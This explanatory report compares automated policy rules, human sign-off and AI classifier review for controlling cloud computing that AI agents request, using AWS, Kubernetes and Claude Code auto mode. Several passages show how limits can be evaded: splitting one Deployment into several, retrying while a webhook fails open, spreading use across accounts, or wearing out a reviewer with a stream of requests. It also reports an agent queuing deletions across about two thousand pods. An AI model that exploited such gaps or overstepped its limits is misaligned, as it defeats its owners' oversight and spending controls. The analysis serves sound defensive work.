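# Automated policy rules and case-by-case human approval as ways to control computing resources

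## Two ways for people to control what runs on their computers

Any organization that owns or rents computers has to decide which programs may run on them, on how many machines, for how long and at whose expense. The power to make these decisions is *compute control*, and organizations exercise it in two main ways. Under *policy-as-code*, they write rules in a machine-readable language, and software enforces those rules on every request they cover. Under *sign-off*, a named person approves a specific action before it happens.

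Until recently, computing resources were usually requested by a person or a script that a person had written. Increasingly, the request comes from an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as starting machines or changing configurations. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, distinguishes agents from ordinary software because they make decisions as they run instead of following preset instructions. The makers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for launching computing jobs across clouds, describe giving a coding agent 16 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The agent read instructions for the tool, then launched and managed the clusters on its own so that it could test a dozen or so ideas at once. This account comes from the tool's own makers, but Amazon's cloud-computing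 business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also offers a toolkit that lets agents obtain computing resources, and the customer pays for whatever the agent provisions.

### How a request becomes a running program

AWS's *Control planes and data planes* divides cloud services into two parts by function. The *control plane* is the software that receives and carries out requests to create, change or delete computing resources. The *data plane* does the services' work and includes running machines. Most control over computing resources happens at the control plane, because a program cannot run on a machine until someone has started it.

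Two widely used systems handle such requests in much the same way. One is AWS, whose permission system AWS's *How IAM works* describes. The other is Kubernetes, the common system for running software on clusters of machines. In outline:

1. The control plane identifies the caller, by a password, a certificate or a token. Both systems accept people and programs as callers, and both put them through the same checks.
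2. It checks permissions. Software gathers the details of the request (who is calling, what action, on which resource) and compares them with the policies that apply. AWS refuses by default, so some policy has to allow the action, and a single explicit denial defeats any number of permissions.
3. It checks contents and limits. In Kubernetes, *admission controllers* can read the object that the caller wants to create, and can alter or refuse the request. AWS compares a launch with the account's *quota*, a limit on how much of a resource may be in use. As AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains, a launch that would exceed the quota fails, and the caller must then cut usage or ask for more.
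4. It starts the machines. At AWS this means finding a physical host with spare capacity, attaching network and storage, and issuing credentials, after which the program can run.

Rules act at steps 2 and 3. They can also act earlier, since many organizations describe their machines in code files and have software check changes to them before any request goes to the cloud. Rules can even treat agents differently from people, to a limited extent. AWS marks requests that arrive through its own servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which agents reach outside tools, and a policy can allow or refuse marked requests. The mark shows only the route a request took, not whether an agent or a person made it. South observes that services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they would log the user's own, so an agent that has its user's credentials and calls AWS by another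 route could well be mistaken for the user.

Every check in the sequence above permits, refuses or (in Kubernetes) alters a request, and none of them holds it while a person decides. People therefore act outside the sequence. The software that runs the agent can pause and ask its user before sending the request, and a colleague can review the file that describes the machines. South also describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the request for approval to a person's own device, with a message explaining the action, while the agent continues other work. The cloud provider can also be involved, as when AWS reviews all requests to raise its machine quotas. Someone can still shut the machines down later, but some of the computing will already have happened.

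### Policy-as-code, sign-off and model-based review

*What is policy as code (PaC)?*, an IBM explainer by Chrystal China (2026), describes the usual steps in policy-as-code. An engineer writes a rule in a text file, specifying which fields of a request matter, the conditions on them and the outcome if those conditions hold. Colleagues review and test the file like any other code. A *policy engine* then loads the rule. When a request comes in, the engine checks it against each rule's conditions, combines the outcomes into one decision and returns that decision with a message identifying the rule the request broke. One of her examples is a rule that rejects requests for large machines in a test environment, with a message asking the developer to pick a smaller size. The same request under the same rules gets the same answer, regardless of the time or who is on duty.

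South recommends separating the component that decides whether to allow a request from the one that enforces the decision. A gateway intercepts the request, a separate service returns "permit" or "deny", and the gateway acts on that result. This lets a security team manage the rules for many applications in one place. It also means that much of an organization's control over its computing resources can sit in a service that most of its staff never see.

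Sign-off means that a named person reviews a single action before it happens and approves or rejects it. This definition deliberately excludes broader approvals. A manager who approves a budget has not signed off on each machine it pays for, and an engineer who approves a rule has not signed off on the requests it later allows. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was built around this kind of sign-off. In its manual mode, it asks the user for approval before running commands or modifying files.

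Since then, a further arrangement that fits neither description has become common. In *model-based review*, an AI model decides whether an action may proceed. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". Fixed rules first let through file reads, searches and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Most other actions go to a fast check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reviews it again with longer reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or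 ends the process if there is no user to ask.

The classifier resembles policy-as-code in that people wrote much of the text it works from. Its prompt is a fixed template with more than twenty rules about what to block and slots where an organization can name the systems it trusts. But a policy engine tests whether a field in the request meets a condition, so anyone who can read the rule can work out the answer beforehand. The classifier has to judge, for example, whether a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) thereby agreed to overwrite the code's stored history, and no line in the prompt settles that. Its verdict also differs from human approval because nobody looked at the action.

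Anthropic reports that the classifier in auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. The classifier also let through 17%, or about nine, of a small sample of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

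Auto mode has nonetheless become the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for several subscription plans from August, citing among other things an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. It also describes a long session at Anthropic in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (a pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

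### One request among 2,000

Suppose an organization receives 2,000 requests a day for computing resources, and one of them comes from an agent that wants 64 GPU machines for 72 hours. The purchase would be ordinary. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes reservations of up to 64 such machines for some machine types and regions. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors at $41.528 an hour in US regions, before a revision due in October 2026. With these machines, the agent would have 512 GPUs, 32 times as many as SkyPilot's agent had, and the 4,608 machine-hours would cost about $191,000.

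AWS charges the fee when the customer makes the reservation and does not allow cancellations. Machines in the reservation do not count against the account's limit on machines rented on demand, so that limit would not stop the agent, although AWS separately caps such reservations at 256 machines across an organization on any one date. The agent buys the reservation and launches machines into it through separate requests, so a rule or reviewer that checks only launches would act after the organization has spent the money.

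Suppose the organization has a rule that agents may reserve at most 16 machines. The policy engine compares 64 with 16 and rejects the request almost at once. The agent gets a message, but people may never learn of the refusal. If the limit is 100, the engine approves the request just as fast, and people may not notice the purchase until someone reads the bill. With either limit, the result depends on what the machines are for only if someone made the purpose a field in the request and wrote a condition on it.

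A human reviewer could ask what experiment the agent wants to run, whether eight machines would be enough, and whether another team ran the same experiment last month. She could also judge a request foolish even though it follows the rules. But this takes time, and she may be asleep when the request arrives. If she had to review all 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each, and her attention would decline as requests accumulated, a problem known as approval fatigue.

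### Rules choose what people see, and people choose the rules

In practice, then, an organization that wants sign-off on large purchases needs something to pick them out. *Agentao* (2026), which presents software for running agents under a policy, writes the choice as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

T stands for the tools, A for the arguments an agent can give them, Σ for the state of the run and P for the policy in force. Each action the agent proposes gets one of the three results, and only "prompt" involves a person. A rule that produces "prompt" is an *ask rule*. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a working version in which software scans the code an agent has just written and, if it finds a call to a sensitive tool, pauses the agent until somebody approves. An organization can also make that approval automatic, in which case no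 person signs off.

In the example, an ask rule for anything above 32 machines might send the approver 20 requests a day, leaving her 24 minutes for each. That workload is manageable, but someone else has chosen which requests she sees, and she hears nothing of the other 1,980. If a colleague raises the threshold to 100, the agent's request for 64 machines no longer reaches her, even though her formal powers haven't changed. Under the design in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a policy change like this would reach every agent immediately. The paper also proposes ready-made templates for stating which actions need prior approval. It recommends first trying a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done, and keeping a record of which version was in force at each step.

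Rules can also override the approver. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies an action in Claude Code applies in every mode, including the one meant to skip permission prompts. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission. If such a rule blocks the request for 64 machines, an approver who wants to allow it has to get the rule changed.

Rules also depend on human decisions, since somebody has to adopt them. In China's worked example, an engineer proposes a rule that web services must use encrypted connections, another engineer reviews it, and it takes effect only after passing its tests. The reviewer judges the text of the rule before the requests it will govern exist. A rule that covers all 2,000 requests a day will apply to 730,000 requests in the year after that one review. Some rules get less thought. When a user of Claude Code clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, a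 typed instruction by which an agent operates a computer, the approval of a single command becomes a standing rule. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either done this or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Both arrangements involve human judgment, so the important questions are where it enters and whether it still governs what runs by the time the machines start. Someone who approved a limit of 100 machines in January, with human researchers in mind, has in one sense authorized an agent to spend $191,000 in October, but it is much less clear that anyone decided the agent should spend that money.

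## How written rules permit, refuse and cap a workload

An organization can apply rules at several points between the agent requesting 64 GPU machines and getting them. These rules differ in what they can measure and whom they apply to, and some take effect only after the organization has spent the money.

### Service control policies

Companies that use AWS often give each team or project its own account and arrange the accounts in a tree. The tree has a root at the top and groups of accounts, called *organizational units*, below it. A *service control policy* sets the maximum permissions that accounts can have. An administrator can attach one to the root, a unit or a single account, and it applies to every account at or below that point.

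As AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains, these policies grant nothing. The agent also needs an ordinary permission in its own account, and it can do only what both allow. AWS's *SCP evaluation* gives the rest of the logic: every level from the root down to the account must have a policy that allows the action, and a denial at any level overrides all of them. Leaving aside some other types of policy that AWS also checks, the test for a request r is

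permitted(r) = allow₀(r) ∧ allow₁(r) ∧ … ∧ allowₙ(r) ∧ ¬deny(r) ∧ granted(r)

Level 0 is the root and level n is the account. For a request r, allowᵢ(r) is true if at least one policy at level i allows it, deny(r) is true if any policy at any level denies it, and granted(r) is true if a permission in the account allows it.

Policies at different levels therefore narrow one another, but allowing policies at the same level add up. In one of AWS's scenarios the root has two policies, each of which allows two services, and the accounts below may use all four. An administrator who attaches a short list of approved services next to a broad one restricts nothing, and AWS warns against relying on such lists alone. The broad list is also the starting point, because AWS attaches a policy of its own, FullAWSAccess, to every level. The policies in AWS's *Service control policy examples* leave an allowing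 policy like that in place and add denials. In the same style, this policy refuses GPU machines everywhere except AWS's Ohio region, us-east-2:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "ec2:InstanceType": ["p*", "g*"] },
        "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-2" }
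      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:PurchaseCapacityBlock",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "us-east-2" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement covers launches, and applies only when the machine's type begins with p or g (AWS's names for its GPU machines) and the region is not Ohio. The second covers buying the reservations in the running example. It doesn't need to specify a machine type, because AWS sells these reservations only for machines with AI chips. Without this second statement, the agent could reserve 64 machines in Oregon for about $191,000 but not be allowed to start them.

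If the agent asks for machines in Oregon, AWS refuses, and an administrator of the agent's account can't override the refusal. If it asks for Ohio, neither statement applies and the request continues at its full size. The number 64 appears nowhere in the policy, and there is no good place to put it. AWS lets a condition test a machine's type and region, among other things, but not the number of machines a launch requests. The request to buy a reservation doesn't even contain that number, because it refers to AWS's offer by an identifier. An organization that wants to limit agents to 16 reserved machines has to enforce the limit somewhere else, perhaps in a gateway that looks up the offer before passing the request on.

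Service control policies bind even the root user of an ordinary account, the login that otherwise has full control of it. They do not bind the *management account*, which owns the organization, so an agent with credentials there could start GPU machines in any region. They also do not bind *service-linked roles*, the identities through which AWS's own services act in a customer's account. The service that automatically adds and replaces machines uses one. AWS calls the policies "coarse-grained guardrails". According to Towards the Cloud, an independent site about AWS, each level can have at most ten policies of up to 10,240 characters each.

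### The same workload on Kubernetes

Suppose instead that the organization already has the machines in a Kubernetes cluster, and the agent tries to run its program on 64 of them. It requests a *Deployment*, an object that makes Kubernetes keep a given number of identical pods running. The request is for 64 pods with eight GPUs each, so that each pod fills a machine.

Once Kubernetes has identified the agent (*authentication*), it checks whether that identity may create Deployments in the agent's chosen *namespace*, a named division of the cluster. This check, called *authorization*, does not depend on the number of pods.

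*Admission* comes next and runs in two phases. *Mutating* controllers go first and may change the request. One of them adds a marking to any pod that requests GPUs, so that Kubernetes can place the pod on machines reserved for such work. *Validating* controllers then check the result but cannot change it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a rejection in either phase ends the request. An organization could have a mutating controller change 64 to 16, but the documentation advises against overwriting what users have set, because users may be confused when they get something different from what they requested, and other parts of the system may break.

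Organizations can write their own validating rules in two ways. With a *webhook*, Kubernetes sends the request to a separate service, which answers yes or no. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine with its own rule language, often does this job, and the same engine can check the files that describe an organization's machines. The alternative is a built-in *validating admission policy*, which runs inside the control plane. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives an example with a limit of five copies. With the limit of 16 from the running example, the whole test is

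`object.spec.replicas <= 16`

where "replicas" is the number of pods. Kubernetes compares 64 with 16, rejects the entire Deployment and returns an error that quotes the failed test. The policy also needs a *binding*, which puts it into force for chosen namespaces. Until someone creates a binding, as Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* points out, the policy does nothing.

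This rule is easy to get around, even by accident. It checks each Deployment separately, so an agent that receives the error could create four Deployments of 16 pods each. Users can also change the number of pods through a separate "scale" request. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that a rule covers such sub-requests only if its author lists them. If the author listed only Deployments, the agent could create one with 16 pods and then scale it to 64.

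A *resource quota* deals with both problems, because it counts what is in use across the namespace. A quota of 128 GPUs allows 16 of the agent's pods, however it divides them among Deployments. But the agent may not notice the refusal, because Kubernetes accepts the Deployment first and then creates its pods through separate requests, which are what the quota limits. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* notes that creating an oversized Deployment succeeds even though some of its pods may never exist. With the quota alone, the agent would see that its request had succeeded but get only a quarter of its machines. Lowering a quota also does not affect existing workloads, so an administrator who cuts the limit after 64 pods have started must stop the extra ones by other means.

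### When the rule checker doesn't answer

A webhook can crash or lose its network connection. Kubernetes waits ten seconds for a response by default, and an operator can set the wait to between one and 30 seconds. If no response arrives in time, Kubernetes rejects the request by default, which is called *failing closed*. The operator can instead set the check to *fail open*, so that Kubernetes skips it and continues processing the request.

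Failing closed stops the agent's 64 pods, but it also stops a colleague's single pod and every other request the webhook covers, possibly including those needed to repair it. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes two webhooks that each check the other's pods, so if both go down together, neither can restart. The project's announcement of the built-in policies (Kubernetes, 2022) warned that an unavailable webhook can make the whole control plane unavailable. Cloud providers face the same hazard, and a fault in Google Cloud's own policy-checking software caused a large outage in June 2025.

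If the webhook fails open, the cluster keeps working during an outage, but the agent's request goes through unchecked. Admission control covers only requests to create, change or delete something, so pods admitted during a two-minute outage will keep running after the webhook recovers. An agent that retries a refused request every minute will succeed the next time the webhook is down, even if it didn't plan to exploit the outage.

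The Kubernetes project suggests letting mutating webhooks fail open and having a validating check examine the result. It also recommends the built-in policies where they suffice, since they need no outside service. These policies can still fail open, though less obviously. A limit such as 16 can be stored in a separate object so that it can differ between namespaces, and the policy's author must choose what happens if Kubernetes cannot find that object. If the author chooses "Allow", deleting the object removes the limit.

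### Quotas before launch, budget alerts after spending

A quota takes effect before a machine starts, whereas a budget alert depends on billing data that arrives later. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns that spending can pass the threshold before the customer receives the alert.

Suppose the agent rents 64 machines on demand at $50 an hour each. They all start just after a billing update and immediately put the account over its threshold. The next update comes eight hours later, includes their full cost and triggers an immediate shutdown. By then the machines have cost 64 × $50 × 8 = $25,600. The actual cost could be higher, because AWS bills usage some time after it happens, so the update may not include all of it, and AWS commits only to refreshing billing data at least once a day.

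| Hours before spending stops | Where such an interval occurs | Spent by 64 machines at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snowflake's budgets, at their hourly setting | $3,200 |
| 8 | AWS budget updates, shorter typical gap | $25,600 |
| 12 | AWS budget updates, longer typical gap | $38,400 |
| 24 | AWS billing data, refreshed once a day | $76,800 |

The delay is partly a design choice. Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) announced that customers of the cloud data company could set their budgets to refresh every hour, at a higher computing cost. But even an hourly refresh would not help with the reservation in the running example, since the organization pays for it in full at purchase. A new account cannot rely on forecast-based alerts either, because AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast.

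A budget can also trigger an action, either automatically or after a person approves it. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, the action can apply a permission policy or a service control policy that blocks new launches, but this leaves the agent's 64 machines running. An action can also stop specific machines, but someone has to specify them, which is difficult if the agent has only just started them. A budget action in the management account can apply a service control policy to another account but cannot target machines there. If AWS's automatic scaling service manages the machines, it will restart or replace any that a budget action stops, unless a second action removes the service's permission to launch them.

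Google Cloud has a firmer limit, but not for rented machines. *Manage spend cap budgets* describes caps that pause new use of a service once its estimated cost exceeds a monthly amount. The caps are available for four services, and each covers one service in one project. They do not stop ongoing use of computing and storage. To stop machines, a customer can connect a budget alert to a script that disables billing. According to *Disable billing usage with notifications*, this shuts down every service in the project, including any unrelated to the agent, and the project may still overspend because of the delay before billing is disabled.

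### Purpose, novelty and totals

An organization could refuse any workload without a label stating its purpose, but the agent writes the label. The Kubernetes documentation says that users can attach notes for a policy service to read, such as a request for an emergency override or a ticket number, but that Kubernetes does not validate them. A policy service could confirm that the ticket exists, but it could not determine whether the workload was worth running. If a webhook selects requests by their labels, users may also be able to skip its check by setting the right label.

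New hardware, services and interfaces cause a different problem, because written rules permit or refuse them without anyone having assessed them. The Ohio policy refuses launches of machines whose names begin with p or g, but it lets the agent launch AWS's "trn" machines, which contain AI chips that AWS designed, on demand anywhere. It also doesn't cover GPUs that the agent rents through SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, because those requests use different actions. A rule can also lose coverage without anyone editing it. When Kubernetes removed an old version of the interface for creating Deployments, webhook rules that named only the old version no longer caught Deployments that users created through the new one. A list of approved services has the opposite fault, since it refuses every new service until someone adds it.

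The third difficulty is limiting the total across accounts. If four accounts may each run 16 machines, an agent with access to all of them can run 64 without breaking a rule. The same goes for four Kubernetes namespaces with quotas of 128 GPUs each. This happens mostly because each limit is counted separately, whereas some limits, such as AWS's cap on reservations, cover the whole organization. The Kubernetes documentation suggests that organizations could write software to watch how much of each quota is in use and adjust the limits, and Open Policy Agent can check a running total if another program supplies one. The total has to be current, or two requests that arrive together could both be approved for the same 16 free machines. An AWS budget in the management account can add up spending across accounts, but only with the delays described above.

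### Testing and proving a rule before use

A rule applies the same way to every request it covers, whereas a human reviewer can tire or be worn down by an agent that keeps asking. An organization can also test a rule before relying on it. AWS recommends trying a service control policy on a separate organizational unit and moving accounts into it one or a few at a time, after checking which services they use. A Kubernetes binding can be set to respond to violations with a warning or a log entry instead of a refusal. A team could log violations of the 16-pod limit for a month to learn whose work it would have blocked.

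Trials like these cover only the requests that people happen to make. *Formal analysis* can cover all of them. A tool translates the policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make the formula true. AWS has built such a tool, Zelkova, for its own permission policies. For the Ohio policy, the question to the solver might be:

Do the rules permit any request to launch a machine whose type begins with p or g in a region other than us-east-2?

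If the solver shows that no such request exists, the organization has a proof that holds for every combination of caller, machine and region, including those no tester would have thought of. If one does exist, the solver produces it as a counterexample. The same method can compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request that the new version permits and the old one refuses. This kind of analysis is much harder for a webhook, which can run any program.

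The proof is about the formula, and it assumes that the software enforcing the policy behaves as the formula does, that the fields in a request are true, and that nobody changes the policy afterwards. It does not cover the management account, where the policy does not apply. It also covers only the question as written. The security team may have meant that no AI computing should happen outside Ohio, but the solver has no information about which machines are good for AI. If the team had added "trn" to the question, the solver would have returned a request to launch such a machine in Oregon. This kind of analysis also considers requests one at a time, so it could prove that no single Deployment exceeds 16 pods while the agent creates four Deployments.

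## What human approval of single actions catches and misses

An engineer asked to approve the launch of a "trn" machine in Oregon would probably know that such machines are good for AI, or could look it up in a minute. That information was unavailable to the solver, so human approval can catch problems that no field in the request records. How often it does so depends on what the approver sees, how much time she has and how many requests she has already read that day.

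### Four forms of sign-off

Many companies send important changes to a *change advisory board*, a group from outside the team that wants the change. The board usually reads a written description of the reason for the change, its risks and a plan for undoing it. For the agent's 64 machines, this might be a page describing the experiment and its price. Members can ask whether the experiment is worth $191,000. If they refuse, the team has to revise the proposal or drop it, and nothing runs in the meantime. But the agent may later send a request that differs from the description the board approved, and the difference could go unnoticed unless someone compares the two.

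A *required reviewer* sees something closer to what will run. Many teams use a deployment pipeline, software that tests each change and then installs it. The pipeline can wait for a named colleague to approve the change before installing it. This reviewer typically sees the changed lines of code and the test results. If she refuses, the old version keeps running. In the example, she might see one line where 16 has changed to 64, with nothing about cost.

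Tools that build infrastructure from code files let an engineer confirm a *plan* before anything changes. The widely used tool Terraform compares the files with what already exists, lists everything it would create, change or destroy, and waits for someone to type "yes". Any other answer cancels the changes. The list can show consequences that are hard to see in the code, for example that a small edit to a database's settings would make Terraform delete the database and build a new one. But the list can run to hundreds of lines, and a reviewer can miss an important one near the bottom.

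An agent's *permission prompt* usually shows the least, often just the next command to run or file to edit. A refusal stops only that action. The agent still has its task and may try another way to do it, so a user who refuses a reservation for 64 machines might then see four requests for 16 machines each, one after another.

It also matters who gives the approval. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from Google's research program on software delivery, describes *segregation of duties*, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve a change so that no individual controls the whole process. Boards meet this requirement, as do required reviewers who did not write the change. A permission prompt may not. The agent wrote the command and its user approved it, so there are formally two parties, but only one person chose the task and judged the result.

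### The hours that review takes

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of the organization's 2,000 daily requests, the work takes about 67 hours a day. With six hours of actual reviewing in a working day, the organization needs about 11 full-time reviewers, or about 22 if each request needs two approvals. It would need still more people to cover nights and weekends, because agents can make requests at any hour.

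A volume of 2,000 permission prompts a day is not unusual. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions while the agent worked. They examined the products as of April 2026, before Anthropic changed Claude Code's default. A single task, such as reorganizing the code that logs users in, can trigger dozens of prompts. Fifty engineers who each ran one task with 40 prompts would produce 2,000 in a day. At two minutes a prompt, reviewing them would take 67 hours in total, or 80 minutes per engineer. No manager would see that total, because each engineer answers her own prompts. Most engineers probably spend a few seconds on each prompt instead.

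An organization can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only about actions that change something. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. At that ratio, a person would review 62 of every 2,000 actions, which would take about two hours. In one case, the agent investigated a nighttime alarm in under 14 minutes and gave the engineer on call a diagnosis and a recommended next step, so she had one decision to consider instead of dozens of small ones. However, this is a team's account of its own product, and investigating alarms involves unusually few changes. Every request to reserve or launch machines changes something, so the same filter would remove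 none of them.

### The record of change boards

Researchers studied approval boards well before coding agents existed, with discouraging results. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a study in which boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms, the board rejected no changes in 2019.

The same article quotes *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim based on surveys of software organizations. Organizations that required approval from outside the team delivered changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Yet outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. Forsgren and her co-authors recommended lightweight review by teammates, combined with automated checks.

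These correlations don't rule out that boards did some good. Organizations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board, in which case the board could have helped bring their failure rate down to average. A team that expects hard questions may also fix or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting, which would raise the board's approval rate. The surveys also counted failures, so they would not include a $191,000 reservation for a pointless experiment if the machines worked.

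DORA's recent research bears on approval only indirectly. Its 2025 report drew on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). One of the findings, as summarized by Harvey (2025) in *DORA 2025*, is that AI improves throughput, but often at the cost of stability. If so, reviewers now have more changes to read, and more of those changes need careful reading.

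### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone does not prove it, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Measuring attention requires knowing which commands users should refuse and counting how many of those they do refuse.

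In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command when asked for permission to run it. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode, its model-based review, on the same commands.

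The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
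| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, so adding a human reviewer may catch few of the commands the model misses.

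The testers also got worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, so part of the drop could reflect differences between long and short sessions. Fatigue also explains only part of the testers' failures, because they approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

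The 13.6% rate may not apply to people in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome, since auto mode lets its agents run longer without interruption. The testers worked outside their own projects, so they had little to lose and may not have known what was normal there, whereas an engineer has more knowledge and more motive to stop a command that would delete her own team's data. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made refusal more likely. Anthropic also doesn't report how often either side refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

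The missing context matters because the main reason to ask a user is what she knows. Wang and colleagues argue that some questions about an agent's actions can't be answered from the user's instructions, however capable the model, because she never wrote down what she would tolerate. Only she can say whether "clean up" includes deleting last month's results. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in its earlier tests of auto mode also came from questions of consent like this one. An experiment with planted commands in an unfamiliar project measures whether people notice obvious danger, but gives them little chance to use what only they know.

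Anthropic also studied people's work on their own projects. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

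The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Not every rejected plan was dangerous, since users also reject plans that are clumsy or aimed at the wrong problem. But the gap shows that people who approve nearly every command will still object when asked to approve a plan. A user can disagree with a plan to run an experiment on 64 machines. By the time she is asked to approve the command that buys the reservation, she has probably already accepted the idea, and the command tells her little about whether it was a good one.

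### When more review makes a system less safe

If attention runs out, an organization can do harm by asking for approval too often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard, a piece of software that gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The probability that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

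r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can check before reliability starts to fall, s is how much it falls with each further review, and r_min is the lowest it can go. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but the chance of catching one drops to 60% at the 45th request and to 20% from the 65th onwards.

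Dangerous actions can then get through in two ways:

share let through = (A + Σ (1 − r(ℓ))) / D

D is the number of dangerous actions, A is the number of those the guard allows without review, and the sum runs over the dangerous actions it sends to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold reduces A but also sends the reviewer more harmless actions. Checking these prevents no harm and leaves the reviewer more tired when a dangerous action comes up later in the queue. Safety therefore rises at first as the guard sends more actions to the reviewer, then falls after a point.

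Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labeled actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

The fatigue in this model is an assumption. Turan chose the shape of the curve without fitting it to data from people, and says that the rise and fall in safety follows from that choice. The results from Anthropic's testers support the idea that reliability falls, but cast doubt on the starting point, since Turan's fresh reviewer is perfect and theirs refused about 17%. The formula doesn't account for rest breaks, and it treats "dangerous" as a settled fact. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52,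 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Even so, the model changes the earlier staffing estimate. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can read 240 in a day. If her capacity were 25 a day and Turan's other numbers stayed the same, her average reliability over those 240 would be about 35%. Keeping every reviewer within capacity would take 80 people for 2,000 requests, not eight. The figure of 25 is arbitrary, but a staffing plan based only on review time will probably provide too few reviewers.

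An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulates an attacker who hides a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. After 50 harmless actions, a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer has produced 44 reviews, and the malicious action has about a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer doesn't tire until the attacker has sent around 100 actions. An agent could tire its user in the same way without malice. If it makes dozens of small requests in a morning and then asks for 64 machines, its user may approve that request as readily as the others.

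### Amazon's outages

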